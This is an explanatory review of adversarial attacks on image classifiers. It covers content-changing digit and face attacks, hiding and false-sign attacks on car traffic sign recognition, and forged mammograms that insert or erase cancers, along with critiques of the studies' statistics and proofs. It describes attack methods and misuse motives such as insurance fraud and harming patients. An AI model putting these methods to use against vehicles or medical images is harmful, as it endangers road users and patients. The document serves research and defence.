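Nobody knows in advance which features of a real picture the classifier ignores, and changing the pixels by following the gradient tends to produce noise instead of a different digit. Tang's team therefore used a generative model called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder turns the list back into a picture. Changing the latent variables alters features such as the shape of a stroke. The team also trained a classifier on the latent variables to act as the judge f₂.

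The attack adjusts the latent variables step by step to reduce a sum:

(judge's loss for the new class) + k × (attacked classifier's loss for the old class) + penalties.

The judge's loss falls as the picture becomes more like the new class, and the attacked classifier's loss stays low as long as its answer doesn't change. The penalties keep the latent variables in the range where the decoder produces realistic pictures. The weight k starts at zero so that the picture can change, then increases to restore the classifier's original answer. In one run, a 4 turned into a 5, but the attacked classifier, a small network with a test error of 2.73 percent, still classified it as a 4 with 99.41 percent confidence. For digits, the paper gives examples but no overall success rate.

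The attack on faces targeted FaceNet, a network that converts each face into a list of numbers and treats two pictures as the same person if the distance between their lists is below a threshold, here 1.242. The goal was to change the apparent gender of 1,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, while keeping each altered picture's distance from the original below the threshold. Thirty annotators judged whether each result was still a face and whether its gender had changed. On average, the attack succeeded 69.8 percent of the time.

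FaceNet is 99.05 percent accurate on a standard face recognition test, so this error rate is high. However, the team cropped the faces to 64 by 64 pixels, and the paper doesn't report how often FaceNet matches an ordinary photograph of a man with one of a woman at that size and threshold. Without this baseline, it is unclear how many of the matches the attack caused.

The team also used StyleGAN, a more powerful face generator, to make images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This version of the attack only requires the latent variables to move at least a minimum distance, and it cannot control which aspects of the face change. In the six examples shown, people's appearance changes greatly, but FaceNet's distances are between 0.63 and 1.05, well within the threshold.

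### Tests of defences

Feature squeezing is meant to detect altered images by simplifying an image and comparing the network's outputs before and after. A large difference suggests that the answer depended on fine noise. Tang's team tested it on 500 digits, reducing each image to pure black and white and smoothing it slightly. At a setting that flagged 5.0 percent of the unaltered digits, it flagged 72.6 to 90.2 percent of the images from four small-change attacks, but only 7.6 percent of the content-changed ones. At the most sensitive setting, it flagged 23.4 percent of the unaltered digits and 30.6 percent of the content-changed ones. The team describe this difference as not significant. Chance would rarely produce such a gap with 500 images in each group, but the gap is still far too small for a useful detector.

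Another defence, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copy. It raised LeNet's accuracy on small-change attacks to 98.5 percent, but accuracy on content-changed digits was only 14.2 percent. Similar outputs are wrong for these digits, because the original and the altered copy belong to different classes.

The team then retrained FaceNet on altered faces from one attack at a time and measured its accuracy on the faces from each attack. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an iterative version of the gradient attack.

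| Retrained on | Content-changed faces | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-changed faces | 55.4% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 11.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 14.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The team conclude from this that defending against one type of attack doesn't help against the other, but the figures support this in only one direction. Retraining on small changes did little to help the network classify content-changed faces, while the network retrained on content-changed faces classified nearly all the small-change images correctly. This second result may be misleading, because the team made all the test images by attacking the original network. Any retraining might have made the small changes ineffective, and an attacker with access to the retrained network could compute new ones.

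### Starting from a real 8

*Adversarial Attack Type I* calls the two types of attack "equally important and irreplaceable". But an attacker who wants an 8 that the classifier reads as a 3 can start with a real 8 and use an ordinary gradient attack aimed at "3". The paper answers this objection by saying that the attacker would need another example, which violates the formal conditions. This is true, but it means that the difference is where the attacker starts. Jacobsen and colleagues had made the same point in 2018. If the size of the change is unlimited, both attacks can produce the same image, and the key difference is the reference image.

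With 3 as the positive class, either kind of change can produce either error:

| Starting image | Small change that people overlook | Content change that the classifier overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 3 | A 3 read as another digit (miss) | An 8 still read as a 3 (false positive) |
| Real 8 | An 8 read as a 3 (false positive) | A 3 still read as an 8 (miss) |

So unnecessary features cause misses, and missing features cause false positives, only when the attacker starts from a real positive. The spheres show this too. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) start from a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ones it ignores. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now calls it an inner point. The content-changing attack produces the same mistake from an inner point.

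An attacker can also easily meet the formal conditions without altering an image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that, without a limit on the change, an attacker can replace the original with any image of another class that the classifier already gets wrong. The digit classifier that Tang's team attacked had an error rate of 2.73 percent, so about 273 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits would work, each as a false positive for some digit.

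Most attackers who want a false positive already have a negative to start from. An intruder who wants to pass as somebody else, for instance, can start from their own face. The content-changing attack is more useful to researchers, for finding features that a classifier has failed to learn. The feature-squeezing results suggest that the attack may also be harder to detect, but the generative model could be the cause. Other researchers had already run small-change attacks through a generative model, but Tang's team did not test the detector on images made that way.

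### Why training against small changes can make things worse

The usual defence against small-change attacks is to train the network to give the same answer for every image within the perturbation budget. This can make the network ignore changes that alter the correct answer. Suppose an attacker can turn a particular 3 into a 5 without changing any pixel by more than 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that answers "3" for every change of up to 0.4 will also answer "3" for the 5. A network trained with a budget below 0.35 could get the 5 right, but it might misclassify the 3 when the digit is moved slightly to one side, because that harmless shift changes some pixels by more than the budget.

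Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, you could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They tested the argument on MNIST. Their algorithm searched the training set for a digit of another class that closely resembled the original after a small rotation or shift, then changed the original to look more like it, within a set limit. One version limited the number of changed pixels instead, and its successful attempts altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit. The table also shows how often two networks, one undefended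 and one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3, gave the changed digits the same labels as people did.

| Change to the digit | Changed for people | Undefended network agreed | Defended network agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the changes of up to 0.3 are within the limit the defended network was trained for, and that row has 21 successful images, so each accounts for about 5 percentage points. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which has the same five authors as the 2020 one, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the digits changed by up to 0.3. It agreed with them on 54 percent of the digits with few changed pixels, slightly less often than the defended network did.

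Tramèr's team provided better evidence by training a series of networks with budgets between 0 and 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the changed digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

The team also attacked a network whose designers had proved that, for 87 percent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On 100 digits that the algorithm had changed within this limit, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. People saw a new digit in 37 percent of cases, so this is the agreement one would expect from a network that almost never changed its answer. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and agreement fell to 12 percent, about the level of random guessing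 among ten digits. The proof is correct, but the answer it keeps constant becomes wrong when the changes turn the image into a different digit.

A network can learn to be this insensitive without losing accuracy on ordinary tests because crude features work well on MNIST, where every digit is centred and upright. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor one in less uniform handwriting. Rotating and shifting the training digits made the defended networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

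How far this applies to photographs is less certain. Tramèr's team chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes, and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere as defences improved. They point out that some CIFAR-10 defences try to resist changes of up to 32 steps out of 255 in each pixel value, which is enough to blend one class into another. At the more common limit of 8 steps, a photograph's content rarely changes, so a classifier is rarely wrong to keep its answer.

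### Photographs reduced to noise

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, start from a photograph and alter it until people can hardly recognise it, while the network still gives it the original label. Their basic method is the fast gradient sign method in reverse, repeated many times:

x ← x − α·sign(∇ₓJ).

Each step lowers the loss J for the original label. It also moves nearly every pixel by the same amount α, however small the gradient is, so the picture keeps changing even when the network is already confident.

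The team tested four ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs that all four had classified correctly. With a perturbation size of 80 steps out of 255 and 250 repetitions, the attacked network kept the original label for 43.5 to 94.4 percent of the images, depending on the network and the variant of the method. The size of the changes is uncertain because the paper's signal-to-noise figures of 6 to 7 decibels imply a typical change of more than 100 steps, not 80. The paper reports no test of whether people could recognise the images, and relies on its own examples and numerical measures of similarity.

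Tramèr's team count an attack as content-changing only if people recognise a different class, so these images do not qualify if people see only noise. They are closer to Nguyen's meaningless patterns, but they start from a photograph and transfer far less well between networks. Some of Nguyen's patterns fooled two networks with at least 99.99 percent confidence each, while the other networks in the 2025 study gave the original label to at most 3.8 percent of the images. An attacker would therefore need access to the exact network. Nie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such images to pass as an authorised user of a face recognition system, but they tested only classifiers of everyday objects and animals.

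## Hiding traffic signs and making false ones appear

Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, which uses a camera and an object detector to find and read road signs. Researchers who study attacks on these systems call a false negative attack a hiding attack and a false positive attack an appearing attack. In a typical hiding attack, the attacker sticks a printed patch on a real stop sign so that the system fails to detect it. In an appearing attack, the attacker puts up a picture that the system detects as a stop sign, although most people wouldn't mistake it for one.

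Hiding a stop sign endangers people crossing the car's path, and hiding a speed limit sign may make the car go too fast. Making a false sign appear mainly endangers the car's occupants and the people behind it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, where sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

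Self-driving cars have some protection against hidden signs. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. Other safeguards are probably less useful against false signs, because braking is normally the cautious response. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) expect a car to brake if it reads a 20 km/h sign, even if its map gives a limit of 80 km/h.

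Attackers also have more choice about where to place a false sign. Hiding a real sign usually means tampering with it, and a routine inspection may reveal the patch. Ma's team suggest that a false sign could go on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a pedestrian's clothing.

Some attacks cause both errors at once, for example by making a car read a stop sign as a 50 km/h sign. Zimmer and colleagues consider this more dangerous than just preventing the car from reading the sign correctly.

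### Hiding attacks on four production cars

Researchers long tested these attacks mainly on research models, and the few who tried a commercial system used a single car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They estimate that their tests covered at least 33.2 percent of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

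The team tested three published hiding attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. These were transfer attacks, with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as the substitute detectors. All tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination of car, sign, attack and substitute.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the papers that introduced the three methods. There were 30 combinations rather than the full 48, presumably because some of the cars recognize only one of the two signs.

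Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination precisely. Zero successes out of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent, because a patch that works 63 percent of the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of 20. By the same calculation, the two attacks that succeeded in all three runs may have a true success rate as low as 37 percent. Both figures are one-sided 95 percent limits and are not in the paper.

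If every attack had worked in 51.6 percent of runs, we would expect only three or four of the 30 combinations to fail all three times, but 28 did. Together, the results show that these patches did much worse on the cars than the original papers would suggest, although the success rate of each patch remains uncertain.

The car tests covered only hiding attacks. They therefore provide no direct evidence about how often the same cars would detect a false sign.

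### Signs that stay in the car's memory

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. This is sensible because a car still has to obey a sign that disappears behind a lorry or leaves the camera's view just before the car reaches it.

If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder and making a false one appear becomes easier. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack only has to succeed at one such moment. For example, suppose each attack fools the detector in every frame of one half of the approach and in no frame of the other half. Both have a 50 percent success rate per frame, but the hiding attack always fails because the car stores the real sign when the attack isn't working, and the appearing attack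 always succeeds because the car stores the false sign when the attack is working.

The team suggest that memory could be a major reason for the low success rate on production cars. However, none of the attacks fooled the one car without this kind of memory, and both successful combinations were on cars that had it. A single car is weak evidence against this explanation, but it shows that something else can also defeat these attacks, such as a patch failing to transfer to the car's detector.

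### Calculating success for the whole approach

Wang and colleagues propose two scores that estimate system-level success from success rates per frame: SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

Suppose that the detector can normally find a sign from a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and it needs at least a time t to store a detected sign. The car covers a distance of vt in that time, so the approach contains

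m = d ÷ (vt)

memorization segments. At 30 mph, with a storage time of half a second, each segment is 6.7 metres long, and a 30-metre approach contains about 4.5 of them.

If a hiding attack succeeds in segment j with probability fⱼ, and the segments are independent, the probability that it succeeds in all of them is f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ. Researchers usually measure success over fixed distances, such as every 5 metres, instead of these segments. With n measured ranges of equal length, each range contains m/n memorization segments, so the formula raises each measured rate to that power:

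SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. If f₁ to fₙ are now its success rates, then

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

Suppose there are five memorization segments and both attacks have a 50 percent success rate in each. The hiding attack then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, and the appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 percent. With two segments, the figures are 25 and 75 percent.

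### New scores for earlier attacks

The team printed the published attacks on stop signs and measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. They knew only that a car takes no more than a second to store a sign, so they averaged the scores over 20 storage times, from 0.05 to 1 second, and three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph.

| Hiding attack | Success per frame, white-box | SysHA, white-box | Success per frame, transfer | SysHA, transfer |
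|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box tests, RP2 targeted YOLOv2, SIB targeted YOLOv3 and FTE targeted YOLOv5, each the detector the attack had been designed for. The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors.

SIB includes both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack looks stronger frame by frame but weaker over a whole approach to the sign. The false stop sign fooled the white-box detector in only 29.1 percent of frames, about a third as often as the hiding patch did, but had a SysAA of 87.6 percent. When transferred to other detectors, the appearing attack succeeded in 31.7 percent of frames and had a SysAA of 64.2 percent, compared with a SysHA of 12.4 percent for the hiding attack.

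The new scores can also change how useful an improvement to an attack appears. The SIB researchers had proposed a pattern with separate parts for long and short distances. Adding it to RP2's appearing attack raised the per-frame success rate from 67.6 to 82.8 percent, but SysAA was already 98.2 percent without the pattern, so it could only rise to 100.

The scores depend heavily on the storage time, which is unknown. Applying the formula to the published white-box rates for SIB's hiding attack at 30 mph gives about 70 percent if the car needs a second to store a sign, 50 percent if it needs half a second and 3 percent if it needs a tenth of a second. The published average of 45.1 percent therefore can't predict how well the attack would work on any particular car.

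The transfer scores also obscure differences between detectors. RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA scores on the six unfamiliar detectors than on the ones they were designed for, although their success rates per frame are lower there. If all six detectors had RP2's average transfer rates, its SysHA would be only about 4 percent at 30 mph. The published figure is 14.5 percent, so RP2 probably worked well on some of these detectors and poorly on others. An attacker targeting one of the vulnerable detectors would do much better than average.

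### Checking the theorem

Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that, if both attacks have the same success rate in each measured range, SysAA is always at least as high as SysHA. Their proof expands SysAA into a sum over every possible pattern of successes and failures. This expansion requires

f^(m/n) + (1 − f)^(m/n) = 1

for each range. Unless f is 0 or 1, this is true only when m/n = 1, meaning that each measured range contains exactly one memorization segment.

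The inequality still holds whenever the approach contains at least one memorization segment, but it needs a different proof. The proof and counterexample below come from checking the mathematics, not from the paper.

Let G be the geometric mean of the success rates f₁ to fₙ, and let H be the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f₁ to 1 − fₙ. The scores can then be written as

SysHA = Gᵐ and SysAA = 1 − Hᵐ,

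so the claim is that Gᵐ + Hᵐ ≤ 1. A geometric mean is never greater than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The ordinary means of the success rates and the failure rates add up to 1, so G + H ≤ 1. Both G and H lie between 0 and 1, and raising such a number to a power of at least 1 can't increase it. The claim therefore holds for every m ≥ 1.

It can fail when m is below 1. With one measured range, a success rate of 50 percent and half a memorization segment, SysHA is √0.5, or 71 percent, and SysAA is 29 percent. The sign is then within range for less time than the car needs to store it, so the formulas are no longer realistic. This doesn't affect the new scores for the earlier attacks, because even at 35 mph with a storage time of one second, a 25-metre approach contains 1.6 segments.

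### Independence and late detections

Both formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if success in one segment is independent of success in the others. Independence is unlikely because the patch, the light and the detector stay the same throughout the approach. In the extreme case, an attack that works in one segment works in all of them. If this happens on half of all approaches, hiding and appearing attacks both succeed 50 percent of the time, and the gap between 3.1 and 96.9 percent disappears.

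Even if segments are dependent, an appearing attack is at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack when their success rates in each segment are equal. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment, so its probability of success can't be higher than the rate in the worst segment. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one, so its probability can't be lower than the rate in the best segment. The production car results suggest that dependence may be strong, since every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times.

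More importantly, the formulas use the success rate for a single frame as the success rate for a whole memorization segment, which may contain many frames. At 20 frames a second, a half-second segment contains ten. Suppose that a car stores a sign only if it detects it in all ten frames, and that each attack has an independent 50 percent chance of success in each frame. Over five separate segments, the appearing attack would succeed only 0.5 percent of the time and the hiding attack 99.5 percent of the time. So a car that requires repeated detections could be easier to attack by hiding signs than by making false ones appear. The advantage of appearing attacks depends on cars storing a sign after a few detections, or on attacks mostly succeeding or failing in all the frames of a segment together.

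The formulas also don't account for whether a detection comes early enough to affect the car's behaviour. In the white-box tests, RP2 hid the stop sign in at least 99.9 percent of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 30 mph, with a storage time of half a second, RP2's SysHA is 2.3 percent over the full 30 metres, but 73 percent if we count only the approach beyond 15 metres.

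A car braking hard from 30 mph, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 13 metres to stop. If it first detects the stop sign from 10 metres away, it will still be going at about 14 mph when it reaches the sign. SysHA counts this as a complete failure for the attacker, so it may understate the danger from patches that work at a distance but fail close up.

An attack that makes a false sign appear can also succeed too late to affect the car's driving. Ma and colleagues tested false stop signs in a driving simulator, running each attack ten times from random starting positions. The simulated car never stopped for SIB's false sign because it detected the sign only at short range. Under SysAA, one stored detection at that distance would count as a success.

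*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar result from earlier simulations, in which hiding attacks that fooled the detector more than 70 percent of the time could still fail to change what the car did. A complete driving system also tracks objects over time, plans a route and controls the car, and these steps can compensate for some of the detector's errors.

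### False signs made with text-to-image models

In November 2025, Ma and colleagues, including two researchers from the earlier car study, tested whether production cars could be made to detect false traffic signs. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to generate images that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector classifies as traffic signs.

The team tested DiffSign on cars from two unnamed leading brands. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so they used false 5 km/h limits and false "Children Crossing" signs instead. They drove past each sign ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either in front of the car or to one side. Someone in the back seat watched the car's display to see whether the sign appeared. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared.

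The attack succeeded in 97 percent of runs, which probably means one failure in 30 or 40, since each scenario had ten runs. The much lower 6.67 percent success rate for hiding attacks is consistent with the argument about memory, but the two studies used different attacks and signs, and possibly different cars. The gap may instead arise because DiffSign transfers better than the older methods. To test whether hiding a sign is harder than making a false one appear, researchers would have to use the same method for both attacks and run them on the same cars.

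The car tests also measured only whether the sign appeared on the display, not whether the car braked. The evidence for braking comes from the simulator, where the simulated car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs. It had time to react because it detected this sign from much further away than SIB's.

DiffSign also worked well on research models. The team printed the false signs as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The overall per-frame success rate was 83.3 percent, but it varied with the sign and the light.

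| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The team argue that, because of spatial memorization, even the night-time stop sign could reach 100 percent at system level. But under SysAA, a rate of 47.8 percent per frame corresponds to a score of at least 94 percent at 30 mph with a storage time of half a second, subject to the same doubts about independence and frame counts.

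To compare DiffSign with other appearing attacks, the team pasted false stop signs into 1,000 digital scenes and ran eight detectors on them. DiffSign's average success rate was 82.7 percent. SIB succeeded 98.6 percent of the time on YOLOv3, the detector it was designed for, but only about 5 percent of the time on the other seven. Wang and colleagues measured a far lower white-box success rate for SIB's appearing attack, 29.1 percent, but a far higher rate, 31.7 percent, when they transferred it to other detectors outdoors. The two studies used different detectors for the transfer tests and different viewing conditions, so SIB's success rates, and the SysAA scores based on them, probably depend heavily on the test.

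### What people see in the false signs

A false sign counts as an adversarial false positive only if people don't see a real sign in the image. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the type in question. For DiffSign's images, 21 percent said yes, compared with 90 percent for ordinary signs. For an earlier text-to-image attack, 68 percent said yes when the images included the word "STOP", so the detector was hardly mistaken in reporting a stop sign.

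The participants also judged whether each image was likely to appear in daily life. Fewer than half (41 percent) thought so for DiffSign's images, compared with 12 percent for SIB and 63 percent for the earlier attack with the word "STOP". DiffSign's images still scored higher than the other images that most people did not mistake for signs.

To test which parts of a stop sign matter to people and to detectors, the team also generated images without the normal shape, colour, lettering or pattern, and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign. Without the lettering, only 19 percent did, but the detector still found a stop sign in 82 percent of the images. Removing the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62 percent. People relied on the lettering much more than the detector did, so it is largely what Tang's team call a missing feature.

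Ma's team propose requiring a detector to read the lettering on a sign. This would make false stop signs harder to disguise, because an attacker would have to include something closer to the word "STOP", which people would also notice. It might also make real signs easier to hide, since damaging the lettering could then be enough to cause a miss, but the team did not test this.

### Attacks in 2026

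*Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes an appearing attack in which pedestrians carry the patches. They can walk together to make the pattern larger and match the car's speed to keep it in view for longer. In several tests, the detector frequently classified the pedestrians as stop signs, but the car did not stop. The study leaves the explanation for future work. One or more of the usual safeguards in a driving system, such as tracking over several frames, might be responsible.

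Other researchers have used near-infrared light, which many car cameras detect but people can't see. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100 percent in physical tests, including some from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They studied both hiding attacks and attacks that change one sign into another, and informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among other companies, of their findings. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues used an infrared display that an attacker can change remotely. They tested it with two traffic signs and 12 classification models at distances of up to 20 metres, and report high success rates. Because the light is invisible, neither attack leaves an obvious patch for an inspector to find. But a high misclassification rate describes the model, and the car tests give good reason not to treat it as the rate at which drivers would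 be in danger.

*AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for object detectors, includes an outdoor test of a hiding attack. A car with a camera started 20 metres from a stop sign with a printed patch and drove towards it. The attack worked on the undefended detector only from frame 126 onwards. If the detector had found the sign in the earlier frames, a car with spatial memorization could already have stored it. According to the study, misses have to continue over many frames before a car breaks a traffic rule, so it also tests its defence in a complete system that controls a car.

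### Defences that hide real signs

Defences against false signs can make a detector miss real ones. Ma and colleagues tested three programs that look for adversarial patches and remove or mask them. NutNet reduced DiffSign's success rate the most, to 44 percent, but it also reduced the detection rate for real signs to 4 percent. This is a higher miss rate than any of the three hiding attacks achieved in the outdoor white-box tests. SAC reduced DiffSign's success rate to 58 percent. NAPGuard kept the detection rate for real signs at 97 percent, but DiffSign still succeeded 83 percent of the time. Ma's team attribute the trade-off to the similarity between their false signs and real ones, which makes it difficult for a defence to remove the false signs without also removing real ones.

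## Removing and inserting cancers in mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes take mammograms of women without symptoms to find cancers early. A diagnostic model is an image classifier that can help by giving each mammogram a score for cancer, the positive class. An attacker with access to the images can cause a false negative by erasing a tumour, or a false positive by inserting one into an image of a healthy breast.

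Missing a cancer delays treatment, and *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão et al., 2026) links missed cancers to worse outcomes. After a false alarm, the woman has to come back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of tissue. These tests will usually show that she is healthy, unless the attacker alters the new images too. If doctors miss a cancer, they have little reason to order more tests, because the mammogram looks clear. The cancer may then go unnoticed until the woman's next screening or until she feels a lump.

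### Who gains from each error

Doctors who earn a fee for each procedure can profit from false positives. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If insurers required a diagnostic model to confirm that surgery was necessary, a doctor like this could alter the images so that the model always did. Insurers can profit from false negatives, so one might alter eye scans that show mild signs of disease in order to pay for fewer operations. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the trial's scans so that a model measured smaller tumours.

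The same group addressed doctors and policymakers about these incentives in a *Science* article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). According to Harvard Law School's *Medical AI systems could be vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, the group argues that competing interests and the billions of dollars at stake make medicine a likely place for such attacks to emerge.

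Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, was more cautious about images. He called image attacks hypothetical because he could find no insurer that used image classifiers to approve claims. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would use such attacks to hurt patients. He expected doctors to hesitate before sending an insurer a fake image, but to be more comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several. Inserting a tumour is much closer to sending a fake image, so it may tempt fewer doctors than subtler methods.

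Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) suggest in *CT-GAN* that an outsider could insert a cancer into a political candidate's scan to make the candidate withdraw, or erase one from a patient's scan to kill the patient. Patients could also add injuries to their own scans to claim insurance money.

### Altering mammograms to fool a diagnostic model

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested both attacks on 4,346 mammograms of 1,284 women from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 had shown no sign of it for at least a year after the mammogram. The team trained a diagnostic model on 80 percent of the patients, validated it on 10 percent and tested it on the remaining 10 percent.

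They then built two generators, one to erase cancers and one to insert them. Each generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell altered images from real images of the class that the generator was imitating. This arrangement is known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator learned to minimise

−D(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖² ÷ ‖x‖²,

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and D is the discriminator's score, which is higher for more convincing images. The second term increases with the total change, which encourages the generator to leave most of the breast alone. Unlike a perturbation budget, it doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so the generator can redraw a small area completely.

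The final test used 74 images with cancer and 364 without, at two resolutions, both lower than that of the original mammograms. The model classified images with scores above 0.5 as showing cancer.

| Images | Correct before the attack | Wrong after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, higher resolution | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer, higher resolution | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
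| Cancer, lower resolution | 43 of 74 (58.1%) | 38 of 43 (88.4%) |
| No cancer, lower resolution | 303 of 364 (83.2%) | 202 of 303 (66.7%) |

At the higher resolution and without an attack, the model missed 30 of the 74 cancer images and raised false alarms on 45 of the 364 others. If the attack corrected none of these errors, it reduced the true positive rate from 59.5 to 2.7 percent and raised the false positive rate from 12.4 to 69.8 percent. These rates are for single images. Most of the women had two images of each breast, so the model may have found some cancers in one view that it missed in the other.

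The paper's main result is that the altered images fooled the model 69.1 percent of the time. This rate pools 319 healthy images with only 44 that had cancer, so it is close to the success rate for inserted cancers and doesn't show how rarely the model found a cancer after the generator had erased it.

### Why a high AUC means that the attack worked

Zhou and colleagues also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.82 for the real images at the higher resolution. They flipped the labels of the altered images, so an image with an erased cancer counted as a negative and an image with an inserted one counted as a positive. With these labels, the AUC for the altered images was 0.94.

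The AUC of 0.94 here means that if we pick at random one altered image of a healthy woman and one of a woman with cancer, the healthy woman's image has a 94 percent chance of getting the higher score. An AUC this high normally means that a model works well, but with labels that describe the patients, it would be 1 − 0.94, or 0.06, which is far worse than guessing.

The team compare 0.94 with 0.82 and take similar values as a sign that the attack fooled the model. A more useful baseline is 0.18 (1 − 0.82), the AUC that flipping the labels would have given if the alterations had left every score unchanged.

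At the lower resolution, the AUC with flipped labels was only 0.79, and the team conclude that higher-resolution forgeries are more likely to fool the model. But at the threshold they used, the lower-resolution images fooled it in 240 of 346 cases, or 69.4 percent, almost the same as the 69.1 percent at the higher resolution. Higher resolution brought the ranking of the scores closer to the flipped labels and made erased cancers harder to find, but it didn't increase the overall number of wrong diagnoses.

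### Why erasing worked better than inserting

The model's accuracy on real images may explain most of the difference between the two attacks. The model correctly classifies 87.6 percent of real healthy images and 59.5 percent of images with real cancers, so perfect removal and perfect insertion should succeed at about those rates. The measured success rates were a little higher, at 95.5 percent for removal and 65.5 percent for insertion, and the lower-resolution results follow the same pattern. This comparison isn't in the paper, but it suggests that removal worked better mainly because the model, at a threshold of 0.5, already tended to classify images as cancer-free. With a lower threshold, it would detect more of the real cancers but also more of the inserted ones.

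The attack also used a copy of the diagnostic model, which a real attacker might not have. The discriminator started as this copy with a different final layer, so the generator learned from a network that initially detected the same features as its target. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train generators on mammograms from elsewhere, but they tested only one diagnostic model, so their results don't show how well the altered images would work against others.

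### A correct answer about a false picture

If a generator convincingly erases a tumour from a mammogram, a classifier that reports no cancer is right about the image but wrong about the patient. This differs from the content-changing attacks on digits, where the image changed but the classifier's answer didn't. Even a perfect classifier would make this mistake, and training it to resist small perturbations wouldn't help, because it should change its answer when a tumour appears or disappears.

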